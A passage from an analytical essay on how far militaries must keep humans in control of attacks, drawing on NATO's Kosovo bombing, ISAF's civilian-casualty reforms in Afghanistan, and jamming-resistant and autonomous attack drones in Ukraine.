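From 24 March to 10 June 1999, NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) to make Yugoslav troops and police leave Kosovo, where they were killing and driving out ethnic Albanians. NATO aircraft released more than 23,000 bombs and missiles, and enemy fire killed nobody on NATO's side. Human Rights Watch, whose investigators visited 42 of the places hit, found that the bombing had killed about 500 civilians in 90 incidents.

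One reason was a rule that generally kept aircraft above 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres) for the first part of the campaign. Anti-aircraft guns near the town of Djakovica, for example, could reach 13,000 feet. Crews would have seen more by flying lower, but at greater risk to themselves.

That cost differs from the one in the launcher example, where keeping the radio link open lets the target escape. According to Amnesty International's June 2000 report *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, officials conceded that bombing from high altitude, which protected crews, had made the campaign less effective. NATO concluded after the war that it had destroyed 93 tanks, but Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators could verify only 14. According to the Guardian, NATO soldiers found huge numbers of wooden dummies. Difficulty telling tanks from dummies may also lead a pilot to mistake a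 tractor for a troop carrier.

NATO denied that the altitude had led to more civilian deaths. Officials told Amnesty International that pilots had abandoned many attacks because they could not identify the target well enough to spare civilians. But the officials also said that a crew at 15,000 feet could check only whether an object matched the planners' description, not whether civilians had moved close to it. Amnesty concluded that the rule made it effectively impossible to suspend an attack when circumstances on the ground changed. This is slightly overstated, since crews did suspend one of the worst attacks of the war, but only after bombing for about 40 minutes.

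In May 1999, the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, set up a committee to advise on whether to open a criminal investigation into the bombing. The committee reported in June 2000 that flying above the reach of air defences was not inherently unlawful, but that commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilians. It accepted that pilots at that height might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye, but thought that modern technology had made up for this in the vast majority of cases. It called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute" and added that a few failures do not necessarily show that precautions are generally inadequate.

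The low number of failures supports the committee's view of the rule as a whole. But a commander has to take feasible precautions in each attack, and the low number does not show that flying lower was infeasible in any particular one. The committee's confidence in technology is also hard to reconcile with what happened near Djakovica.

### The convoy near Djakovica

On 14 April, NATO pilots were looking for the forces burning villages around Djakovica, in western Kosovo. According to the ICTY committee, an F-16 pilot saw three dark green vehicles of uniform shape near a freshly burning house at about 10:30. He took them for troop carriers and bombed the first one at 11:10. A second pilot then saw large vehicles in a nearby courtyard and bombed them at 11:48, after studying the area for more than ten minutes. Survivors told Amnesty International that the first bomb had hit a tractor and its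 trailer, and that people from the column had taken shelter in a house and its yard before the second attack.

South-east of the town, another pilot was examining a column of more than 100 vehicles. The first 20 looked alike from the air and kept an even distance apart, as military vehicles do. The pilot discussed them with an airborne command post, whose staff knew that refugees might be in the column and made further checks that NATO did not describe. The bombing began at 12:19. About 20 minutes later, someone objected that Serb forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. Commanders suspended the attack around 13:00 and sent a slower aircraft, whose crew looked through binoculars and saw what might be civilian vehicles among military ones. The attack then ended. The day's bombing killed 70 to 75 civilians and injured about 100.

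NATO at first suggested that Yugoslav forces were responsible, and took five days to give its full account. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Nato Air Campaign*, no evidence emerged that Serb forces had caused any of the deaths. Some police or soldiers may have been travelling with the refugees, but the group found no basis for the claim that the convoys were mainly military.

The pilots had relied on the naked eye. Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, who presented NATO's findings, said that the vehicles looked like tractors when he and the pilots watched the cockpit video on a large display, although the pilots had been sure from the attack altitude that they were military. The aircraft's equipment had recorded the crucial detail, but the pilots did not recognise it in time. Most of them were alone in their aircraft, flying at several hundred miles an hour while trying to identify the target.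 Unlike a Patriot crew, they needed a closer look rather than more time, since one of them had watched for ten minutes.

General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, recalled in a BBC documentary that after NATO aircraft hit refugees in Kosovo, crews asked to fly lower. They wanted forward air controllers, who find and confirm targets for others, to go down to 5,000 feet, and strike aircraft to dive to 8,000 feet to verify the target before climbing back to 15,000. They acknowledged that this would increase the danger "significantly" but did not want to hit refugees again. NATO officials told Amnesty International that they had changed the rules to require visual confirmation that no civilians were in the target area. Some aircraft flew as low as 6,000 feet in the second half of the campaign. Human Rights Watch describes a further instruction not to attack military vehicles mixed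 with civilian ones.

Both organisations treat these changes as evidence that the earlier precautions were inadequate, and Amnesty argues that NATO should have taken the later ones from the start. The changes show that a closer look was practically possible, at a risk the crews were prepared to take. They do not by themselves prove an earlier breach, because armed forces learn during a war and weeks of bombing may have weakened the defences. The feared deaths among aircrew did not happen, which is encouraging, but their absence gives little idea of how large the risk was.

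The new rules did not stop the killing of refugees either. On the night of 13 May, NATO aircraft bombed what the alliance called a military camp near the village of Korisa and killed as many as 87 displaced civilians. The pilot had seen the silhouettes of vehicles, but a German general speaking for NATO admitted that a pilot at night could not see people sleeping in a house. Yugoslav forces may have held the civilians there as human shields.

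### The train on the Grdelica bridge

Two days before the convoy attack, an American crew bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. NATO said the line carried supplies to Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, and the ICTY committee accepted the bridge as a lawful target. At about 11:40 in the morning, the first bomb hit a passenger train crossing the bridge, and a second bomb hit the train again.

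Estimates of the number killed vary. The committee reported at least ten deaths, while Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* gives 15 identified victims and an assumed total of more than 50.

Officials in Washington told the New York Times that the aircraft was an F-15E and the weapon an AGM-130. Satellite navigation guides this bomb at first, and as it approaches the target a crew member can steer it using video from a camera. The crew could therefore watch the target and change the weapon's course after launch, which is the kind of control a commander gives up by cutting a drone's link.

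General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, described the first strike to reporters the next day. He said the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was concentrating on the aim point on a five-inch screen. Clark said the pilot saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go, but the bomb was locked on and he could no longer divert it. Clark showed a video in which the train appeared very suddenly.

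In January 2000, a German newspaper reported that NATO had shown the video at three times its normal speed (CBS News, *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*). Jamie Shea, NATO's spokesman, told Amnesty International that analysts sped up tapes because they had so many to review, and that the press office had failed to slow this one down. The US Air Force blamed a technical fault. It had discovered the error months after the briefing but had not thought an announcement would be useful.

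Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical study of the footage, argued that the crew had considerably more time than NATO had suggested. The ICTY committee wrote that even on Wenz's estimate the crew had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability", which would last less than three seconds when played at triple speed.

As a rough calculation, suppose the person steering the bomb needed three seconds to notice the train, recognise it and react. Out of seven seconds, four would remain. To shift the point of impact by 100 metres in that time, the bomb would need a steady sideways acceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared (twice the distance divided by the square of the time), or about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity. With one second left, it would need about 20 times gravity, which is hardly conceivable for a heavy bomb. On Clark's account, then, nobody could have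 saved the train. On Wenz's timing, an alert operator might have done so, depending on how sharply the bomb could turn and whether there was a safe place for it to land, neither of which the committee examined.

The committee examined the footage frame by frame. The train became visible only while the bomb was in flight, and the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout. This persuaded the committee that the crew had not aimed at the train, although Wenz believed they had. The committee also saw the aim point drop by a couple of feet within a few seconds of impact. If the operator caused that movement, the bomb was still responding to commands shortly before it hit, but diverting it would have required a much larger movement.

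The committee considered it irrelevant whether the pilot controlled the bomb or, as Wenz thought, a separate weapons officer did, because either would have been busy in a fast aircraft under threat. It seems to have dismissed the distinction too quickly. An officer who does not have to fly the aircraft can give the screen more attention, which could change the outcome when only seven seconds are available.

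The crew had a better chance to protect the train before they launched anything. Amnesty International points out that they or another crew could have flown over the line, looked for trains and waited for any to cross. An extra pass would have exposed the aircraft to danger for longer. But the bridge was a fixed target, and the train was an international service running in the middle of the day, so passenger traffic was foreseeable. The precaution would probably have delayed the mission by minutes.

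The second bomb is harder to defend. By Clark's account, the pilot knew he had hit a train but believed he "still had to accomplish his mission", so he circled back and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud covered the target as the bomb approached, and the train had slid forward, so the bomb struck it again. Clark called the bridge relatively long, but Wenz estimated it at 50 metres, and a five-carriage train would normally be longer than that. If Wenz was right, no point on the bridge was safely clear of the train, wherever it had stopped.

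Amnesty argues that the crew should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the further deaths, and NATO never claimed that it was. When Amnesty's delegates raised the matter in Brussels, NATO officials said they did not know about a second bomb. One of them, Edgar Buckley, added that if Clark's account was correct, there must have been an internal investigation that cleared the pilot. Buckley was guessing about procedure, and his answer does not explain why the bridge had to be destroyed at that moment.

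The ICTY committee was divided on whether the second attack involved recklessness, but its members all agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the crew or their superiors.

NATO restricted attacks on bridges only after it had killed civilians on another one, at Varvarin, at midday on 30 May. Short then told pilots not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that NATO had to strike by day to destroy the Varvarin bridge. For fixed targets like these, NATO could mostly reconcile precaution with the mission by choosing when to attack.

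### What the prosecutor's decision settled

The ICTY committee recommended against investigating any of the incidents, and the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June that she accepted the advice (Amnesty International 2000). This outcome supports NATO commanders, but less strongly than it appears to.

The committee was considering crimes by individuals, and it held that an unlawful attack required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. A commander can therefore break IHL by neglecting a feasible precaution without committing an offence the tribunal could prosecute. On Djakovica, the committee wrote that the crews could have benefited from examining the target from a lower altitude early on, but that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to sustain criminal charges. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of war crimes in NATO's bombing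 but did find violations of IHL, including insufficient precautions to identify civilians in convoys. It thought altitude had probably contributed to the mistake at Djakovica, but called the evidence about altitude's effect on the whole campaign inconclusive.

The committee also had little evidence. It interviewed nobody involved in the bombing, relied largely on public documents and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. NATO officials told Amnesty International that they had investigated several attacks internally but did not consider it useful to release the findings. IWPR reported that Del Ponte told her critics she needed evidence she could take before judges, while Amnesty did not. This is a fair account of a prosecutor's job, but it means that her decision left the lawfulness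 of the precautions largely untested.

The ICTY committee left unresolved the legal question that matters most here, which is how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger to limit civilian harm. It suggested that a "reasonable military commander" would have to judge case by case, and conceded that commanders with different experience might disagree. In its discussion of environmental damage, it accepted that a commander choosing between weapons or methods may consider the risk to friendly forces, the timeliness of the attack and the need to save scarce weapons for later.

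A. P. V. Rogers, a former head of the British Army's legal services, had offered a more definite answer in March 2000, which Amnesty International quotes. In his view, if the target is important enough, higher commanders may accept more danger to the crew so that they can identify it properly. If it is not, and the crew judge that getting close enough is too dangerous, they need not take the risk. But if failing to verify the target would put civilians in real danger, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger, the crew should not attack. On this view, the crew's safety can justify staying high but not bombing something they cannot identify. The exception for friendly forces gives a commander more freedom to attack when troops are under fire than when the target is a bridge.

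### Afghanistan after Bala Baluk

Soldiers on the ground raised that exception constantly in Afghanistan, where NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). President Hamid Karzai publicly asked ISAF to reduce civilian casualties in 2005. New rules that year and directives in 2007 and 2008 failed to prevent further high-profile incidents. In May 2009, an American operation at Bala Baluk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, believed such deaths were undermining the whole mission.

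CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations under government contract, reports that planners began to give more weight to the risk of civilian casualties and to prepare alternatives in advance. For example, they might position troops differently or put snipers in key places so that a unit would be less likely to need artillery or air-dropped bombs. Intelligence staff watched an area to establish its "pattern of life" (what civilians normally did there) so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake routine activity for a threat. CNA also reports that ISAF improved its guidance and training, and that every American soldier sent to Afghanistan received a handbook based on past mistakes.

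Some soldiers complained that the restrictions led to deaths. A patrol caught in an ambush may depend on artillery or aircraft, and a commander who has to make sure no civilians are in a house may send help too late or refuse it.

CNA came to a more favourable conclusion. Civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell over time, and the available data suggested "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties". In some contexts, the missions became more effective. If CNA is right, commanders who expected a trade-off between protecting civilians and winning were largely mistaken.

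CNA offers thin evidence for this. It states the result briefly, without figures, and refers to a 2013 study by Larry Lewis for a Pentagon office that collected lessons from operations. It does not explain how mission effectiveness was measured. Planning, tactics, guidance and training all changed together, so a fall in casualties over time cannot show which of them helped. A count of military deaths cannot settle the matter either, because coalition deaths rose sharply in 2009 and 2010 while the United States was sending tens of thousands more troops into heavier fighting. A fair comparison would have to account for how much fighting each unit did.

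The soldiers' complaint and CNA's finding can both be true. Placing snipers in advance helps a unit that has planned an operation but does little for one that walks into an ambush. The restrictions could have led to deaths in some ambushes while better planning saved as many lives elsewhere, so the average would not have risen. That average is a reasonable basis for a general policy but little help to an officer deciding whether to send aircraft to a particular patrol.

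The result also depends on the mission. ISAF was trying to win the support of Afghans, so sparing civilians directly helped it succeed. An air force trying to destroy radars before a bombing raid gets no comparable benefit from an operator who calls off a strike.

CNA argues from the Afghan experience that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the moment when someone pulls the trigger. It attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, often by people who thought they saw a threat. In its view, the changes after 2009 worked because they moved important judgements to an earlier, calmer stage, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. CNA concludes that human control should extend across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets.

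One of CNA's examples both supports this argument and shows its limits. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone followed vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the soldiers on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack. The people in charge therefore made the wrong decision despite having plenty of time and a live picture. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. This last human check may have saved some people, though it came too late for many of the victims. ISAF had improved preparation but kept the soldier's final decision, so its experience cannot show that preparation alone would be enough.

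### From crews to autonomous weapons

Both campaigns support the view that the safety of one's own forces and the success of the mission legitimately affect which precautions are feasible. Force protection is often a weaker argument with a loitering munition, which puts no aircrew in danger. An attacker can still invoke it if the enemy can trace the radio link back to the operator, or if the target is about to fire on friendly troops. Otherwise, the main risk of keeping human control is that the target will escape.

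Armed forces can measure how much a precaution hinders the mission. After a few dozen flights, they can know how often defenders detected or jammed the operator's link to the drone, how many targets escaped as a result, and how often operators used the link to call off a strike that would have hit civilians. NATO's changes during the wars in Kosovo and Afghanistan suggest that a precaution may hinder a mission less than commanders expect. A commander with one drone and one launcher cannot run an experiment, but can consult records from similar missions if the enemy has not changed its methods since.

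The altitude rule is a poor precedent for cutting the link altogether. It gave pilots a worse view of the target but left them able to stop an attack. At Djakovica, staff doubted that the convoy was military, another crew went to look, and NATO suspended the bombing with most of the column's 100 or more vehicles still intact. The ICTY committee twice mentioned this suspension when it explained why it saw no case for prosecution. If NATO had instead released munitions programmed to attack columns of evenly spaced vehicles, and had no way to recall them, staff could not have stopped the attack once they doubted the target.

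The ability to stop an attack is useful only if the crew believe they are allowed to stop. The crew at Grdelica had a camera, control over the bomb and time to circle round, but they attacked again because they thought they still had to destroy the bridge. An order that let them postpone the strike might have changed that decision, but better equipment would not have.

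## Attack drones in Ukraine: oversight that jamming cuts off

The crew that bombed the Grdelica bridge could watch through the bomb's camera and steer the bomb until shortly before impact. Drone pilots in Ukraine have the same kind of control, but defenders often jam their radio link in the last few hundred metres. The attackers must then accept that most of their drones will miss, or let an onboard computer finish the attack. This is the strongest practical case for lowering human control, because the attacker cannot choose to keep a link that the enemy has jammed.

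### How a pilot loses the drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge and a camera in its nose. The camera sends video to the pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. Unlike a consumer drone, it does not steady itself, so the pilot has to control its tilt, turning and power all the way to the target. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for which the American research centre CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

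A jammer drowns out the signal between pilot and drone by broadcasting strong radio noise on the same frequencies. Russian units use large generators to jam wide areas, and portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone can therefore fly for kilometres without trouble and lose contact with its pilot just as a protected tank comes into clear view. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

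Automated terminal guidance takes over for this last part of the flight. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the target area while the display shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the jamming starts early, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. From that moment the onboard computer steers the drone towards the selected point, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link survives.

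A competing module from a company called The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm tracks the target in the video and another flies the drone.

A pilot who locks on farther from the target gives up more oversight. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds and a full kilometre in 36. CSIS gives one kilometre as the average range at which such software recognises targets in combat. In those times, a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 125 metres and 500 metres respectively. A pilot who locks on from a kilometre away therefore has to be sure about much more of the road than one who waits until the edge of the jammed area. Waiting is a precaution, though the pilot risks losing the link before locking on.

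### Following a target and finding one

In a VGI-9 attack, a person picks a particular tank and the computer only follows it, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. Resistance to jamming does not by itself make a weapon autonomous (Outlook India, 2026). The drone is at level 1 on Sharkey's scale, except that the person cannot call off the attack after picking the tank.

That chance can matter, because the soldiers in the vehicle may climb out with their hands up, or the tracker may slip from a military lorry to a civilian one passing beside it. Still, the pilot has judged one object, in view, less than a minute before impact, which is much easier than the judgement a commander has to make before activating an autonomous weapon.

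A drone that picks its own target may carry very similar equipment. ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, has a camera and a computer whose software can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks. A pilot can use it to find a tank and lock on. Its maker is also working towards drones that find and attack targets within a set zone without any communications, but recognising a minivan does not establish that soldiers are using it.

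In 2025 Bondar, writing for CSIS, concluded that fully autonomous weapons were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. A year later, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judged that Russia had probably sent one into combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found computers powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communications equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones selected targets independently in flight and apparently used visual markings to coordinate with one another. Russia kept using them despite civilian casualties.

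*Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports a manufacturer's account of a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions would also have covered a medic or a wounded man. The test was a one-off, and an attack on a target that a person has locked on to is a poor precedent for it.

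### What the hit rates show

CSIS's interviewees, from several military organisations and companies, agreed that drones reach their targets about 10 to 20 per cent of the time without automated guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. CSIS says this makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but that holds only if the unguided rate is near 20 per cent. Going from 10 to 70 per cent would be a sevenfold improvement. CSIS also reports that attackers now need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine unguided ones. These numbers roughly follow from the success rates, so they add little independent support.

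The improvement is probably large, but the figures are estimates by people who use or sell the equipment. Some of the improvement comes from replacing weak pilots. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, and guidance would only about double that rate. A strike also counts as a success if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius. The drone will probably hit the tank somewhere, which may be good enough in a field, but on a narrow street an error of a few metres could put the explosion against a house. Manufacturers claim greater precision, such as about 90 centimetres for ZIR against targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour.

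The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a September 2026 test that provides firmer evidence. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on from at least 500 metres away, and the pilot then let go of the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice.

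The test is not very demanding. A drone that hits three times out of four would pass about 84 per cent of the time, which is consistent with six passes out of seven, but a drone that hits only half the time would still pass half the time. The ministry does not mention jamming or civilian traffic on the range. The ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes a separate trial in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of electronic interference. Some completed the whole programme.

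The ministry also says the number of successful strikes with AI guidance grew tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. That number could have risen simply because soldiers flew many more guided drones.

These numbers all measure military success, but not how often an operator with a working link would have called off a strike to spare someone. A drone that follows the wrong van and hits it would raise the hit rate. But automated guidance can also protect civilians. An FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot over a village comes down with its explosive charge, and fewer drones will be lost this way if attackers need two per target instead of eight. If jamming has already left the pilot unable to call off the strike, an automated final approach to a target the pilot has just checked may be the safer way to finish the attack.

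### Whether the link is really gone

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, makes a broader claim in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an article on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. He says the requirement that a person approve every strike is "effectively dead". He argues that approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

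Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make any movement close to suicidal. Others estimate that it is 15 to 20 kilometres deep and growing. Jamming is routine within the zone, and operators report more engagements than they can properly review.

Of the three shortages, only the loss of the link is clearly the enemy's doing. A pilot hunting a parked vehicle often has time to look before locking on. The attention each drone gets depends on how many a commander assigns to each operator. A manually flown FPV drone takes all of one pilot's attention. Carey says Ukraine plans to have fewer operators supervising more aircraft but gives no ratio, and reliable counts are hard to find. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes a similar limit in defence, where one person can handle only so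 many incoming drones a minute. Unlike a defender, who cannot choose how many drones arrive, an attacker creates the shortage by launching more than the operators can supervise, although an outnumbered army may have few operators to add.

A fibre-optic cable can often replace the lost radio link. The drone unreels the thin cable behind it to carry video and commands, and radio jamming cannot affect it. The cable also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. In the missile launcher example, the operator could keep watching without alerting the defenders, provided the launcher was within the cable's reach.

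Russia has tested a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", expected the cable's weight to reduce the drone's warhead and range but still let it strike up to 20 kilometres away. That would cover most of the zone in which Carey considers individual approval untenable. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that Russian forces still relied mainly on radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked trained operators. Such a shortage can prevent a particular unit from using fibre today, but an army can train more operators.

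Another way to extend control is to use a larger "mothership" drone, which can carry small drones closer to the target and relay the operator's commands from above the hills. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that motherships were becoming more common while operators and jammers competed over frequencies. CSIS warns that relays are not always available or reliable. Satellites can provide a long-range link, but only while the provider allows it. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russian forces looking for alternatives to the American network Starlink to repeat the results of their January 2026 strikes on Ukrainian supply routes.

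Better radios also help. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine reconnaissance drones that used fixed frequencies, and they performed badly under Russian jamming. Its next model resisted jamming much better. The V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance drone from another American company, passed a test against seven powerful jammers in 2024. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. People could identify the target from a live picture, even though the rockets had no operator. However, the attackers needed an expensive aircraft and a rocket launcher for a job that commanders might prefer to give to a cheap drone.

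Operators can sometimes keep oversight of an attack by waiting. Gosselin-Malo describes operators exploiting momentary weaknesses in the enemy's jamming. An attacker can also destroy the jammer first, or wait until a vehicle has left a village so that losing the link matters less. Waiting does little harm if the target is a parked supply lorry, but may be unacceptable if it is a gun shelling friendly troops.

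Whether oversight is unavailable depends on the unit, the place and the time. A team with one radio-controlled drone, facing a tank that is about to fire, may have no way to keep control during the last nine seconds. Its commander then only has to decide whether the attack is lawful without a veto. If the commander also has fibre-optic drones in the dugout, the duty to consider other weapons and methods requires considering them before the launch. Their smaller warhead and shorter range are military disadvantages that count in judging whether using the cable is feasible, but they do not make oversight impossible.

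Armed forces can keep these distinctions in practice. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers decide for each mission whether to use automatic guidance. A general rule that jamming has ended individual approval would give up that approval even on flights where the link still works. Carey concedes that approval is still possible with fibre-optic drones and in areas with less jamming, but he argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because hurried operators end up just signing off on the machine's choices. He is right about hurried operators, as the Patriot cases suggest, but that does not show that approval is useless when a pilot has enough time and a fibre-optic connection.

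### Carey's map of permissions

Carey proposes moving the main human decision from the individual strike to the choice of a program and a place. The program alone cannot be enough, he argues, because one drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight, and a jammed drone cannot receive a new program on the way. He therefore ties the drone's autonomy to its position and the time:

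1. An authority certifies how reliably each type of drone can carry out each program. The program specifies which kinds of target the drone may attack, under what rules and with how much autonomy.
2. Commanders divide the map into cells, classify each by risk and set a ceiling on autonomy there. A suitably certified drone may choose its own targets in a cell with no civilians or friendly forces. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating may do so, and any other drone needs direct human control.
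3. The commander opens a cell for a limited period.
4. The crew load the map and the times before launch. The drone changes its program when it crosses a boundary or when a period ends, using its own clock and navigation, so it needs no radio message.
5. When the period ends or the drone crosses a boundary, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until it receives a new designation.

Every cell would have a named author, a time of approval and an expiry time. After a mistaken strike, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified. Armies already use similar measures, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which commanders open and close at set times. The scheme would make the ICRC's proposed limits on place and duration much more specific.

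How well it protects people depends first on how old the map is. Suppose staff find a cell empty at noon and open it for half an hour. In that time, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour can reach it from 2.5 kilometres away, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can reach it from 25 kilometres away, the full depth of the drone zone on one side of the front. Opening the cell for only five minutes cuts these distances to about 400 metres and 4 kilometres. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs nine minutes to reach a cell 15 kilometres away, so the information may be out of date before the drone arrives.

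Many civilians stay away from the front because moving near it is dangerous, so the problem is smaller than the arithmetic suggests, but it remains. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a 2025 report by Beskrestnov that a medical facility serving the Pokrovsk area attributed 70 per cent of soldiers' and civilians' injuries to FPV attacks along highways. Civilians were evidently still using those roads. A commander could not infer that a cell was empty from the danger there, and would need recent evidence.

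Carey's example of a low-risk cell is also weak because he defines it only by the absence of civilians and friendly forces. It could still contain other protected persons, such as enemy medics, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. In such fighting, anyone who gives up may have to do so in front of a drone. Letting the drone choose individual soldiers as targets would make the risk of hitting protected persons much worse. Restricting autonomous strikes to tanks and artillery would reduce that risk, though a damaged tank may have a wounded crew inside.

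A drone with an accurate map can still misjudge where it is. Without satellite signals, it can estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration, but small errors accumulate. If the sensor is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error grows with the square of the time, reaching 18 metres after one minute, 450 metres after five minutes and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Real drift is more complicated. Drones can correct it by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, but fog, snow and darkness make that harder.

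Carey would not let a drone operate autonomously where the uncertainty about its position exceeds what the cell can tolerate. This would severely restrict drones in small cells. If a drone may be 200 metres off in any direction and must stay inside a cell one kilometre square, it can safely use only the inner 600 by 600 metres, or 36 per cent of the area. If it may be 450 metres off, it can safely use only 1 per cent. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

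The certificates can also go out of date. CSIS reports that both armies use decoys and camouflage, that dense urban surroundings confuse recognition software, and that engineers must keep retraining it as the enemy adapts. A rating given in open country in June may be of little use in a town in September, and each retrained version in effect needs a new certificate.

Carey does not explain what the most restrictive mode would be for a drone that has lost its link. Direct human control is impossible by then, so the only safe meaning is that the drone must not attack. It would also need somewhere harmless to come down. On this reading, the scheme is fairly strict in populated areas, because the attack ends if the cell requires human control and the enemy has jammed the link. The proposal therefore supports reducing human control in areas recently checked and found empty more than it supports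 Carey's broad claim that individual approval is dead.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency had initially reported two deaths and nine injuries, according to Outlook India. The New York Times later investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings.

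The drones were Molniyas. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* described an earlier version whose software could lock on to a target and follow it. By summer 2026 Beskrestnov was warning of a version that worked on its own. Three days before the deaths, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quoted his advice that a drone detector "no longer saves you".

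Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could see the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course. They said the computer's code showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise.

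The investigators used this to reconstruct which choices people made and which they left to software. People picked the petrol station, programmed the route and launched the drone. The software was meant to pick the exact point of impact, probably the station's propane tanks. It apparently never did. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded beside it.

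The physical evidence against remote control is strong, since a drone without an antenna, a cable or any transmissions has no obvious way to receive orders. The account of what the software was searching for is less certain, because it depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists reading the code of an enemy weapon, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal one.

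The strike also may not have been the first of its kind. The Insider says it caused the first documented civilian deaths from such a system, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe they were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But Bondar had already linked the autonomous V2U to civilian casualties in April.

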